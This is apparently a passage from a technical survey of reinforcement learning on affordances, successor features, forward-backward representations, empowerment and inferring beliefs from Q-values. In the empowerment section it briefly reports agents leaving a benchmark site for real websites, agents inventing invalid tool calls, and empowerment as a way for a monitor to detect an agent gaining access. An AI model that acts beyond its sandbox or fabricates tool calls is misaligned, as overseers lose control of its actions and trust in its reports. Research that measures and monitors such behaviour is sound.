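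For the robot at the locked door, suppose the intent of "open the door" is that the door will certainly be open at the next step. With a sound key the distance is 0, and with no key it is 1. The worn key opens the door half the time, so its distance is ½(|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5. If the designer sets ε to 0.1, opening the door counts as feasible only with the sound key. The distance doesn't depend on the reward for docking. A worn key with docking worth 10 and a sound key with docking worth 5 produced the same Q-value of 4.5, but their distances are 0.5 and 0.

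Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine. An agent that has to sleep soon may get a negative reward for drinking coffee, but the machine still affords making it. This expresses Gibson's point that affordances don't change with the observer's needs, in a form that a program can check.

The affordance set depends on which intents the designer lists. Suppose an agent can step up, down, left or right on a grid. If the intent is any change of position, the set contains every step except those into a wall. If the intent is to move left, the set contains only leftward steps from cells with no wall on their left.

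### What a smaller set saves and costs

A planner that ignores most actions has less to learn and less to search, but it may miss a good plan. Khetarpal and colleagues prove two bounds on how much it can lose. The first is for a planner that uses the intents as its world model, so that it assumes every action does what it ought to do. Let R_max be the largest reward available in one step, and ε the largest mismatch between an intent and the real outcome. The planner then loses at most

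2εγR_max / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, no policy can earn more than 10. A mismatch of 0.01 limits the loss to 1.8, but a mismatch of 0.1 gives a limit of 18, which guarantees nothing.

The other bound is for a planner that learns its world model from data. It learns only about pairs in the affordance set and treats all others as impossible. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most

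2R_max / (1 − γ)² × ( 2γε + √( log(2|AF||Π| / δ) / 2n ) ).

Here n is the amount of data, |AF| is the number of pairs in the affordance set, and |Π| is roughly the number of policies that could be optimal under some world model of those pairs. The term 2γε comes from the mismatch between intents and outcomes, and the square root comes from limited data. For example, with 100 states and four actions in each, there are up to 4¹⁰⁰ policies, but only up to 2¹⁰⁰ if the affordance set leaves two actions in each state. For δ = 0.05, the planner then needs only a little over half as much data to keep the square root the same size.

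The best size for the set therefore depends on the amount of data. When data are scarce, a small set protects the planner from errors in a poorly estimated world model, and the set can grow as data accumulate. However, the formula has no separate term for a useful action that the set leaves out. More data can't restore such an action, because the planner treats it as impossible.

The experiments show this trade-off. On a 19 × 19 grid where actions often failed, the planner learned from short sequences of random moves. With 25 to 200 sequences, the loss was lowest for a set of affordances of intermediate size, and with more data larger sets did better. In separate tests on grids up to 25 × 25, using affordances also reduced planning time, especially on grids larger than 15 × 15.

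In these tests, the experimenters supplied the affordances. They also trained a small network to predict affordances for an agent in a box divided in two by a wall. The four intents were to move right, left, up and down. A hand-written function checked whether each recorded move satisfied an intent, for example whether the agent had moved right by more than a set distance. The network learned to predict the result of this check from the state, the action and the intent. Total variation would be a poor test here because it treats a landing point slightly off target as a completely different state.

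Khetarpal and colleagues then trained a partial world model, which makes predictions only for afforded actions, and compared it with a full model trained on every move. The two kinds of model had similar training losses but behaved differently when tested on a push of 0.75, longer than any in the training data. For a push away from the wall, all the partial models gave reasonable predictions, while only one of the five full models did. For a push into the wall, full models could predict that the agent would pass through it. The affordance network ruled that push out, so the partial model made no prediction for it. Because the affordance network had learned where the walls were, the partial model only had to learn that the agent moves by the length of the push.

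Neither network used the reward in training, so an engineer could replace the reward and keep both networks. Options and goals can be changed separately in this design because the designers built them that way. But the worlds were very simple and people wrote the intents, which Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Skills that last several steps

*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to multi-step skills, called "options" in reinforcement learning. A skill such as driving across town passes through many states, so its intent is a distribution over whole trajectories. In practice, a designer would usually specify only how the skill should end, for example with a passenger in the taxi.

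They tested the idea on a standard problem in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to collect a passenger and drop them at one of four marked places. There are 500 states and 75 skills: driving to, picking up at, and dropping off at each of the 25 squares. This gives 37,500 state-skill pairs. Removing the skills that only drive somewhere leaves 25,000 pairs. Keeping only pickups and drop-offs that end at the four marked places leaves 4,000, and a network that learned the affordances alongside the world model reduced this to 2,000.

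The set of 25,000 made no significant difference. With the set of 4,000, the agent needed much less data to learn the task, but only when the set determined which experience the agent collected and learned from. Applying the set only during planning, with the same world model, didn't improve the success rate, so the benefit came mainly from focusing what the agent learned and much less from shortening the list it chose from.

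An option set that filters experience in this way also limits what the world model learns. If an engineer later adds the missing skills, the agent will have little information about what they do.

### A language model as a partial world model

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) use a language model both to list the afforded actions and to predict their results. They divide intents into task-agnostic and task-specific ones. Picking up a red block is task-agnostic, because a robot with a gripper can do it whenever nothing is on top of the block, whether its job is to build a tower or clear the table. Stacking the red block on a blue one is task-specific. An affordance is robust if, for a randomly drawn task, the action has at most a δ chance of missing its intent by more than a set tolerance.

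They prove that an agent that reliably completes long sequences of instructions must have information in its policy about what its afforded actions do. If the agent handles tasks of up to n steps, and its chance of success is within ζ of the best possible, an observer can recover the transition probabilities from its policy with a typical error of

½√( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ).

For ζ = 0.1, this is about 0.28 when n = 4 and 0.055 when n = 100. The proof assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic and that some policy can get from any state to any other. It covers only afforded actions, so even a very capable agent may know little about the effects of its other actions.

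A second theorem concerns how limiting an agent to its affordance set affects random search. If a task requires one exact sequence of five actions, random search takes 20⁵ = 3.2 million attempts on average with 20 actions to choose from, but only 4⁵ = 1,024 with an affordance set of four. If the set lacks a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Trying actions outside the set with a small probability solves this problem. If that probability is adaptive, the search is slower than with the best fixed probability by at most a factor proportional to the length of the sequence.

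In the experiments, a simulated robot arm had to move coloured blocks close to each other. The full model was a language model that predicted the result of any action the search tried. For the partial model, the language model first listed the afforded actions, using a prompt with rules such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. The search had a budget of four simulations. With three blocks, the results were:

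| Method | Search score | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | More than 4 | 40 | More than 10 |
| Partial model, affordances from the language model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial model, correct affordances supplied | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The partial model found rewarding states that the full model missed, but it made slightly more calls to the language model. With seven blocks, the average cumulative reward was 0.21 for the partial model and −0.84 for the full model. These averages come from only four runs, and the partial model's standard deviation was 0.62, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

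Another test isolated the effect of the affordance list by giving the planner a perfect simulator, so it couldn't be wrong about the consequences of any action it considered. When the experimenters made the list inaccurate, the search failed badly. An agent with an accurate world model and the right reward can therefore still fail if its affordance list is wrong.

### SayCan: multiplying usefulness by feasibility

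*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system in which researchers at Google combined a language model with learned estimates of feasibility on a real robot. The researchers wanted to stop the language model from suggesting steps that the robot couldn't take. For example, if someone mentions a spilled drink, a language model may recommend a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one.

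In SayCan, each of the robot's skills has a short description, such as "find a sponge". A language model gives the probability that this description is a good next step for the user's instruction. A learned value function gives the probability that the robot will complete the skill from its current state. SayCan multiplies the two probabilities and carries out the skill with the highest product. It then adds that skill's description to the language model's prompt and repeats the process until it selects "done".

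Here is an invented example. A user asks the robot to water a plant, and the watering can is out of sight.

| Skill | Useful? (language model) | Feasible? (value function) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the watering can | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find the watering can | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the mug | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 |
| Go to the door | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.020 |

Picking up the watering can has the highest language model score, going to the door has the highest value function score, and finding the watering can has the highest product of the two. Once the can is in view, the two scores for picking it up might rise to 0.80 and 0.85, for a product of 0.68.

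An engineer can inspect this product's two factors, usefulness and feasibility, to see why the robot passed over a skill. The Q-value of 4.5 for opening the door has no such breakdown. The engineer can also change one factor without the other. A new instruction changes the usefulness scores, and a correction for a damaged gripper changes the feasibility scores.

The feasibility score is itself a value. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it didn't, and treated the result as the probability of success. If that probability is p, the expected return is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The two are equal only if rewards aren't discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a skill that always succeeds but gets its reward ten steps later has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A skill that succeeds half the time and gets its reward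 after one step has a value of 0.45, so the less reliable skill would look more feasible.

The score also depends on what counts as completing the skill. People watched videos of the robot, and an attempt counted as successful if two out of three agreed that it was. If they had been stricter about knocking things over, for example, the robot would have had different affordances. The score is specific to a policy, too. Many of the robot's movements came from policies that imitated demonstrations, whereas the value functions came from reinforcement learning, so a score may not have matched the success rate of the policy moving the arm. SayCan therefore separates the value of completing a skill from the skill's usefulness for an instruction, but it doesn't completely separate affordances from value.

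Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where the robot had trained, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74% successfully. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions that estimate feasibility, it chose a correct sequence for 67% of the instructions in the mock kitchen. Removing them had the largest effect on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, reducing correct plans from 64% to 18%. Of SayCan's errors, 65% came from the language model and 35% from the feasibility estimates.

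### Affordance maps in robot policies

SayCan chooses from a fixed list of skills, whereas a vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. Some recent versions of these models also predict an affordance map, which marks the parts of the image where the robot should act.

*Afford-VLA* (Wang, Fu et al., 2026) adds a few trainable inputs to the image and the instruction. The model uses them to score each patch of the image for its relevance to the requested action. It then averages the visual features of the 16 highest-scoring patches and passes the result to the part of the network that generates movements. Training adjusts the scoring to match labelled examples and to reduce errors in the predicted movements.

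On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the full method succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 95.4% without a map. The success rate was 96.5% with a map from an external program, and 95.9% when the model predicted a map but didn't use it to generate movements. These are small gains over a baseline that already succeeded most of the time. On a real robot arm, the full method succeeded in 80% of 20 attempts to put a cup on a plate and 70% of 20 attempts at a task with a fork and a bowl. It succeeded only 14.6% of the time at stacking blocks in another simulation. Wang and colleagues suggest that stacking may depend more on the path of the movement than on where to touch the block.

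*AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) adds three predictions to an existing policy called Pi0: which object to act on, where to touch it, and its three-dimensional shape and position. The success rate rose from 94.4% to 95.8% on LIBERO, and from 45.5% to 62.9% on LIBERO-Plus, which changes things such as the camera angle, lighting and layout. Yu and colleagues credit much of the improvement under new camera angles and robot positions to extra robot data. But a version trained on the same robot data without affordance predictions reached only 92.4% on LIBERO, so the data alone don't explain all of the improvement. Pi0.5, a newer policy, scored 84.2% on LIBERO-Plus, so adding affordances did not make up for a weaker starting policy.

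Afford-VLA scored 78.1% on LIBERO-Plus, but this doesn't show that it is the better design, because the two papers report different scores for Pi0 on the same test. Wang and colleagues report 53.6%, and Yu and colleagues report 45.5%. Most of the gap comes from the tests with sensor noise, where the scores are 79.0% and 16.4%.

Both models predict the map from the instruction as well as the image. If a cup and a fork are on the table, the map for moving the cup may leave the fork unmarked, although the robot could pick up either. The map therefore shows which of the robot's affordances are relevant to the current task. A map predicted from the image alone would come closer to showing what the robot can do, since it would mark every object the robot could grasp.

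Some evidence suggests that these maps work best when trained jointly with the robot's movements. When Yu and colleagues froze the affordance module after its first stage of training, the success rate on LIBERO fell to 67.1%, and they concluded that affordances and control have to be learned together. But the frozen module also missed later training on labelled robot scenes, which may explain part of the drop, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment an external map still did better than no map. Joint training may improve performance but make the map harder to interpret. Once training on movement errors has adjusted the map, it may encode more than where to act, and only steering the policy would show whether editing the map changes anything besides where the robot acts.

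### Targets that a planner can't reach

Some planners use a generative model to generate possible future states, choose one as a target, and then work out how to reach it. The model may generate an impossible state. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most planners of this type accept such targets without checking whether they are feasible, which leads to what he calls delusional planning. He distinguishes permanently from temporarily infeasible targets. For our robot, a charging point inside a solid wall would be permanently infeasible, and a room locked until morning would be temporarily infeasible.

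The robot pushes against a wall because it is trying to reach a charging point that it wrongly represents as being inside the wall. Someone watching could easily mistake this failure for a bad goal.

Zhao uses a separate network, a feasibility evaluator, to estimate whether the agent can reach a proposed target, so that the planner can reject unreachable ones. If the evaluator were trained only on targets the agent had reached, it would have no examples of what to reject.

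Zhao tested the evaluator on agents that plan just before they act and on agents that plan in the background to improve their value estimates. In background planning, misjudging what is reachable can distort those estimates. For example, if the planner imagines a charging point inside a wall with a reward of 10, the Q-value of moving towards the wall will rise. The evaluator can reject such updates. He reports significant improvements in several kinds of planning agent.

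### Do intents bring purposes back in?

These methods arguably never fully separate options from purposes, because an intent is a result that somebody desires. The taxi experiment supports this view. The taxi can drive to any of the 25 squares, but the most helpful set of skills contained only those ending at the four places where the task requires it to stop. Khetarpal and colleagues also describe their method as removing "choices that are unlikely to improve the planning outcome", which sounds more like a judgement about usefulness than possibility.

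In 2020, Khetarpal and colleagues introduced intents so that affordances could carry over between environments with different rewards. Later work developed this idea by distinguishing task-agnostic from task-specific intents.

Affordances are distinct from values. A transition function marks no action as impossible, so saying that the robot can't open the door requires naming a result, in this case the door being open. Gibson also named a result when he said that a seat affords sitting. People's purposes influence which results they ask about and how much failure they tolerate. Once they have fixed both, whether an action achieves the result depends on the environment and the agent's abilities, not on the reward.

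An affordance set leaves out actions that match none of the agent's intents. If a robot has intents for fetching keys and opening doors, its affordance set won't include scratching the door frame or blocking a fire exit. If its training also discards every move that completes no intent, its world model may never learn about those outcomes. Khetarpal and colleagues leave for future work the long-term side effects of actions that match no intent. Anyone who treats the affordance set as a complete list of the robot's possible actions will therefore underestimate what it can do.

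How well the reply works for a given system also depends on how general the system's intents are. A gripper can pick up an uncovered block whatever its job. The taxi's option set stays the same when the passenger changes, but it would have to change if passengers could get on and off anywhere. An instruction-conditioned map can change with every request. Engineers can measure this generality by keeping the environment fixed, changing the reward or the instruction, and checking how much of the predicted option set changes.

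## Representations learned without a fixed reward

Some training methods are designed to separate what an agent can bring about from what it should pursue, so that someone can give it a new goal later. The agent either learns about its environment without a reward or stores the reward separately from everything else.

### Successor features

A Q-value combines a prediction of what will follow an action with the reward for each consequence. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed storing the prediction by itself. His successor representation describes a state by how often an agent following a fixed policy will visit each state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) extended this idea to successor features, which can predict anything measurable about a step, such as whether the agent picked up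 an object.

Suppose a list of numbers φ describes each step, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, r = φ · w. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.) Substituting this into the definition of the Q-value under a policy π gives

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

= E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w

= ψ^π(s, a) · w.

The weights w come outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted totals of each feature. They satisfy the same one-step rule as Q-values, with features in place of rewards, so an agent can learn them with ordinary reinforcement learning. It can learn w separately by fitting a linear model that predicts the rewards it receives from the features.

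Suppose a robot's world has three places in a row: a corridor, a workshop and a charging bay. In the corridor or the workshop, the robot can move on to the next place or stay where it is. Reaching the bay ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Each place has one feature, which equals 1 when a step ends there and 0 otherwise. The robot learned with a reward of 10 for reaching the bay, so its policy is always to move on.

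If the robot moves on from the corridor, it reaches the workshop after one step and the bay after two, so ψ = (0, 1, 0.9). If it stays for one step and then follows its policy, ψ = (1, 0.9, 0.81). The table shows the values of both actions in the corridor under three sets of weights.

| Reward for each step ending in the corridor, workshop, bay (w) | ψ · w for moving on | ψ · w for staying | Best possible values |
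|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 10) | 9 | 8.1 | 9 and 8.1 |
| (0, −2, 10) | 7 | 6.3 | 7 and 6.3 |
| (1, 4, 0) | 4 | 4.6 | 40 and 37 |

In the second row, entering the workshop gives a reward of −2. The robot can correctly calculate the new value of moving on as 1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 10 = 7 without any new experience. Here an engineer can change the robot's goals separately from its representation of options by overwriting w and leaving ψ unchanged.

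Barreto and colleagues suggest that the weights could reflect which features are available as well as what the agent wants. A weight of zero on coffee might then mean either that coffee is worth nothing or that the machine is empty. A Q-value of zero has the same ambiguity.

### How old goals persist in the predictions

The bottom row of the table shows a case where the method fails. The best plan is to enter the workshop and stay there, which earns 4 per step and is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. But the stored predictions make staying in the corridor look better, at 4.6 against 4. If the robot keeps using them, it will stay in the corridor at every step and earn a total of only 10.

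The predictions are accurate for the policy under which the robot learned them. That policy spends one step in the workshop on the way to the bay, so the workshop appears to give a reward only once. The bay no longer gives any reward, but ψ still reflects the robot's habit of driving there, and an engineer could guess the old goal from it.

*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) compares two agents on a 10 × 10 grid, one that learned successor features ψ and reward weights w and one that learned Q-values directly. The goal moved to a different corner every 100 episodes. The successor-feature agent averaged 34.5 steps per episode, and the Q-learning agent averaged 99.5. But the successor-feature agent began each new task with almost random moves, which gradually became less random. In another run,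 30% of its moves were random throughout. It learned to reach the first goal, but ran out of time after the goal moved. When a goal like the first one returned, it succeeded easily.

Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem with generalised policy improvement. The agent keeps a library of successor features, one set for each policy it has learned. Given new weights, it calculates the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value anywhere:

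π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w.

Suppose our robot also learned to stay in the workshop, when w was (0, 4, 0). Under that policy, its successor features for moving on from the corridor are (0, 10, 0). With the new weights (1, 4, 0), moving on is worth 40 and staying in the corridor is worth 37, so the robot now enters the workshop and stays there.

If the stored values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every policy in the library. It can do better than all of them, because it may follow different policies in different states. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε / (1 − γ). Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss compared with the best policy for the new reward:

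loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest old w + ε),

where φ_max is the largest possible length of the feature list. In the example, the nearest old weights are at a distance of 1, so the loss is at most 20. The actual loss is zero. With only the original policy for reaching the bay, the bound would be about 216, which is no help.

In a simulation with four rooms, the rewards for three kinds of object changed between tasks. Over 250 tasks, agents using this method earned more than twice the average return of another method that reused old policies. Barreto and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to reach four targets, and it got better at reaching eight others it had never trained on. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had built the test goals into what the arm learned to predict. An agent with a library of this kind depends less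 on any single past goal but still depends on the collection of past goals and on the choice of features.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, replace the library with a continuous family of policies. Each policy π_z has a code z, which is a list of d numbers. The agent explores without rewards, or learns from a recording of earlier exploration, and trains two functions:

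- The backward representation B(s′) gives d numbers for each state, summarising the ways to reach it.
- The forward representation F(s, a, z) gives d numbers summarising where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows π_z.

Training adjusts both functions until F(s, a, z) · B(s′) matches the discounted number of later visits to s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. π_z is the policy that takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

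When someone supplies a reward function r, the agent turns it into a code by averaging over states in the data:

z = E[r(s′)B(s′)].

An action's expected return is the sum, over all states, of expected visits times reward. Since F · B gives the expected visits, this sum equals F(s, a, z) · z. The policy π_z therefore picks the action with the highest Q-value under its own predictions, which makes it optimal for r if F and B are exact. To send the robot to one place, an engineer can set z to B of that place and subtract a multiple of B for any place the robot should avoid. The robot needs no planning or further training.

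In the three-place world, B could mark each place separately, and z would then be the same as w. For the weights (1, 4, 0), the policy π_z stays in the workshop, so F for moving on from the corridor is (0, 10, 0) and the value is 40. A fixed ψ can't give this answer because it predicts the results of only one policy, but F can because it takes the goal code as an input. F still predicts only what the agent will do given a goal, so finding out what the agent *could* do requires trying many codes. If F · B is close to zero for a place whatever the code, the agent probably represents that place as out of reach.

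*P-BFM* (2026) applies the method to humanoid robots. The code computed from the reward specifies the robot's task, and a policy that also receives perceptual input handles the terrain.

### Which rewards and environments the method can handle

Compressing a reward into d numbers loses information. Touati and Ollivier point out that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. They also suggest limiting B to the features that matter, if the designers know them in advance. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they trained B only on the character's position. The agent could then pursue any reward that depended on position, but had no code for a reward that depended on something else. F still received the full state, so this choice mainly limited the goals the agent could represent, rather than the information available to it.

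*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. It would need at least 400 for a world with 100 states and four actions, and infinitely many for a continuous world. With fewer numbers, the errors in the predicted values are arbitrarily large for some rewards. The proof doesn't show that anyone would choose these rewards.

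Training is also circular. F has to predict where π_z leads but also defines π_z, so each update to F changes what it has to predict. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard proof of convergence doesn't apply, although they leave open whether another proof might. In a test with only three states and three actions, the predicted visit ratios still had an error of about 0.04 after 100,000 updates.

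Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, predicts only the results of the policy that collected the data. In the small test, its errors fell below one in a million. Across ten benchmark domains, it outperformed the original method on average, by 24% according to the paper's abstract and by a factor of 1.4 according to its results, though it scored lower in two of them. However, it improves on the policy that collected the data by only one step, so a robot with data from trips to the charging bay could again decide to stay in the corridor.

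These agents can also fail when the environment changes. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, trained agents on mazes with doors and walls in different positions, without labelling the layouts. The standard method averaged the futures seen in different layouts, and the resulting policy was poor in all of them. In two of the environments, it did no better than random movement. An agent trained this way may encode the task "reach the far room" correctly and still run into a wall.

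Bobrin and colleagues added a network that infers the current layout from a short recording of movements without rewards. On new four-room layouts, this raised the score from 0.15 to 0.40. Grouping the goal codes used in training by layout, which mixes layout information into those codes, raised it further, to 0.61. A version that instead received a label for each training layout scored 0.90 on those layouts but only 0.10 on new ones.

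The training data also matter. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent trained on a fixed dataset can misjudge actions outside it, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier versions of the method did worse on small, uniform datasets. For some objectives, the best policy is to choose at random, and *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method may fail to find such a policy. Training without rewards removes the influence of any one reward, but the data, the features and the size of the code still determine which goals the agent can pursue well.

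### Measuring options without a goal

Empowerment puts a number on an agent's options without using any goal. It is the amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about later states. If S′ is the later state and A the action, the information is

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)],

summed over all actions and states. It measures in bits how much someone learns about the later state from knowing the action. Empowerment in the classical sense is the highest value that any way of choosing actions can give. When every action has a certain result, it equals log₂ of the number of distinct results.

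A robot on a grid can try to move north, south, east or west. In the middle of an open room, each move leads to a different square, so the robot's one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a cupboard with only two squares, side by side, a robot in the western square can move east, but walls block the other three moves and it stays where it is. There are two possible results, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

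Empowerment measures how much control the robot has over where it ends up, not how many places it might end up. If the floor of the open room were so slippery that every move sent the robot to a random square, the robot could still end up in many places, but its empowerment would be 0 because its actions would carry no information about which one.

In the cupboard, the robot's actions carry 1 bit only if it moves east half the time. They carry 0.81 bits if it chooses all four moves equally often, and none if it always moves east. Researchers often measure effective empowerment, which uses the agent's actual policy instead of the one that would give the most bits. By this measure, an agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero there, even if it has many options.

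### Empowerment in language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) measures effective empowerment from text. Simple counting fails because text can describe the same state in different words, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". The paper's method, EELMA, uses a language model to convert each observation and action into a list of numbers. It then trains networks to distinguish the observation that actually came later from others drawn at random. One score uses the current observation and the action, and another uses the observation alone. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action adds about the later observation.

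EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values in two tests, a text version of a grid game and Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. When the descriptions were paraphrased, EELMA's typical error in the grid game was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 bits for direct counting.

They then compared empowerment with task reward in WebArena, a set of websites for testing browsing agents, and τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents that call tools.

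| Tasks | Models | Relation between empowerment and reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit, shop administration | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3, Qwen2.5-32B | Rank correlation 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | Same four | Flat |
| WebArena, all pooled | Same four | 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | Three sizes of Qwen2.5 | Same ranking |
| τ-bench: retail | Same three | Reversed |
| τ-bench, all pooled | Same three | 0.71 |

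These comparisons cover few models, all since superseded, and the pooled figure for WebArena is modest. Three sets of tasks were exceptions. Song and colleagues suggest that the shopping tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching pages. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen's empowerment was high relative to its poor results because 40% of its runs left the test site for real websites. In the retail tasks, the smaller models made up invalid tool calls and got back various error messages, which counted as different states.

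Empowerment picked out one step that matters for security. In a modified shop-administration task, the agent had to find a username and password and log in. GPT-4o with a short memory did so in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid details and −0.094 for typing invalid ones (true empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can). The benchmark gave no reward for logging in, so a monitor using empowerment might detect an agent gaining access even if nobody had listed that action in advance.

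### Are "many options" free of values?

No task reward enters the calculation of empowerment, but the calculation needs a list of states, and someone has to decide which differences count. Suppose pressing against a wall of the cupboard leaves a scratch there. Recording the scratches changes the comparison between the two rooms:

| Differences that count | Cupboard | Open room |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 bit | 2 bits |
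| Position and scratches | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Scratches only | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The robot, its actions and the rooms are the same in every row. Someone who cares where the robot can go will say it has more options in the open room, while someone who cares only about damage to the walls will say it has fewer. Aronowitz's claim that values can be part of how possibilities are divided applies here to the person measuring the agent.

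One argument is that some ways of dividing the world into states are better than others regardless of anyone's goals, because they support better predictions. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) shows that merging two states can make the result of an action depend on what the agent did earlier, so that the merged state no longer predicts what comes next. This rules out some divisions, but positions and scratches are both predictable, so predictability alone is no reason to prefer one over the other. Vereecken and colleagues build state descriptions from "outcomes", which they define as relevant to reward but not tied to one task. The resulting division doesn't depend on a particular goal, but it still depends on the kinds of goal people expect the agent to have.

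EELMA's divisions come partly from a language model trained on human text, but its treatment of error messages shows that these divisions can differ from what users care about. Song and colleagues exclude goals and rewards from the estimator, but they vary the agents' behavior by giving them prompts with different goals, and effective empowerment depends on that variety. The theory that links empowerment to average reward also assumes that rewards are spread evenly over states, which is seldom true of people's goals. For example, Song and colleagues note that one good job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

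Once the states are defined, empowerment does not depend on any single reward, but the choice of states can still reflect values. Anyone using empowerment to compare agents can calculate it under several plausible ways of defining the states and check whether the ranking stays the same.

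## What values and behaviour reveal about beliefs and goals

Successor features separate an agent's goals from its predictions by design. Most agents aren't built this way, and an observer may have only their Q-values or behaviour as evidence. Knowing an agent's goals often lets the observer infer what it believes about its actions, and an observer who knows how the agent reasons can narrow down its goals. Without knowing either its goals or how it reasons, the observer can't determine them from behaviour alone.

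A set of Q-values is more informative than a single one. In the locked-door example, a Q-value of 4.5 for "open the door" was consistent with either a worn key or a halved docking reward. Once the door is open, docking is worth 10 to the robot that had the worn key and 5 to the robot with the halved reward, so an observer who can also read the Q-value for docking can tell the two situations apart.

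### Different worlds with the same values

Even a full set of Q-values can leave an agent's beliefs ambiguous. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which only reaching the goal earns a reward. If that reward is 1, arriving in a cell d steps from the goal is worth γ^d. With γ = 0.9, arriving in a cell one, two, three or four steps away is worth 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 or 0.656, respectively.

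Suppose the agent is at a junction. The cells to its left and right are both two steps from the goal, along different corridors, and the cell behind it is four steps away. Moving left or right is worth 0.81, and moving back is worth 0.656. We can tell from these values which moves bring the agent closer to the goal, but not which cell "left" leads to. If an engineer swapped the left and right controls at the junction, every Q-value would stay the same. Two world models that produce the same values are value-equivalent.

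This ambiguity causes no problems until the goal moves. Suppose the agent has also learned Q-values for a second goal, one step beyond the left-hand cell.

| Cell | Value for the first goal | Value for the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Behind | 0.656 | 0.729 |

The values for either goal alone don't distinguish all three cells, but each cell has a different pair of values. The Q-values of "left" for the two goals are 0.81 and 0.9, which match only the left-hand cell, so the observer knows that "left" leads there.

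### P-learning

Q-learning adjusts an agent's values until they fit its environment. Letcher and colleagues reverse this with P-learning, which holds the values fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until it fits them. The method needs the agent's Q-values, its policy, and the reward function for each goal.

Let M be a table with one row per goal and one column per state. Each entry is the reward for arriving in that state plus γ times the value of continuing from there. For a given state and action, let P be the list of probabilities of each next state, and Q the list of Q-values, one per goal. A Q-value is the average of the arrival values, weighted by their probabilities, so

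MP = Q.

P-learning starts from a guess P₀ and repeatedly applies the update

Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ − αMᵀ(MPₙ − Q).

MPₙ gives the Q-values that would follow from the current guess, so the bracket contains the guess's errors. Multiplying by Mᵀ (M with its rows and columns swapped) converts these errors into a correction for each next state, and α sets its size.

In the worn key example, arriving at an open door has a value of 9, arriving at a shut door with a snapped key has a value of 0, and trying the door has a Q-value of 4.5. If the initial guess is a 0.2 chance of opening and a 0.8 chance of snapping, the predicted Q-value is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, which is 2.7 too low. With α = 0.01, the update raises the estimated chance of opening by 0.01 × 9 × 2.7 = 0.243, to 0.443, and further updates bring it to 0.5.

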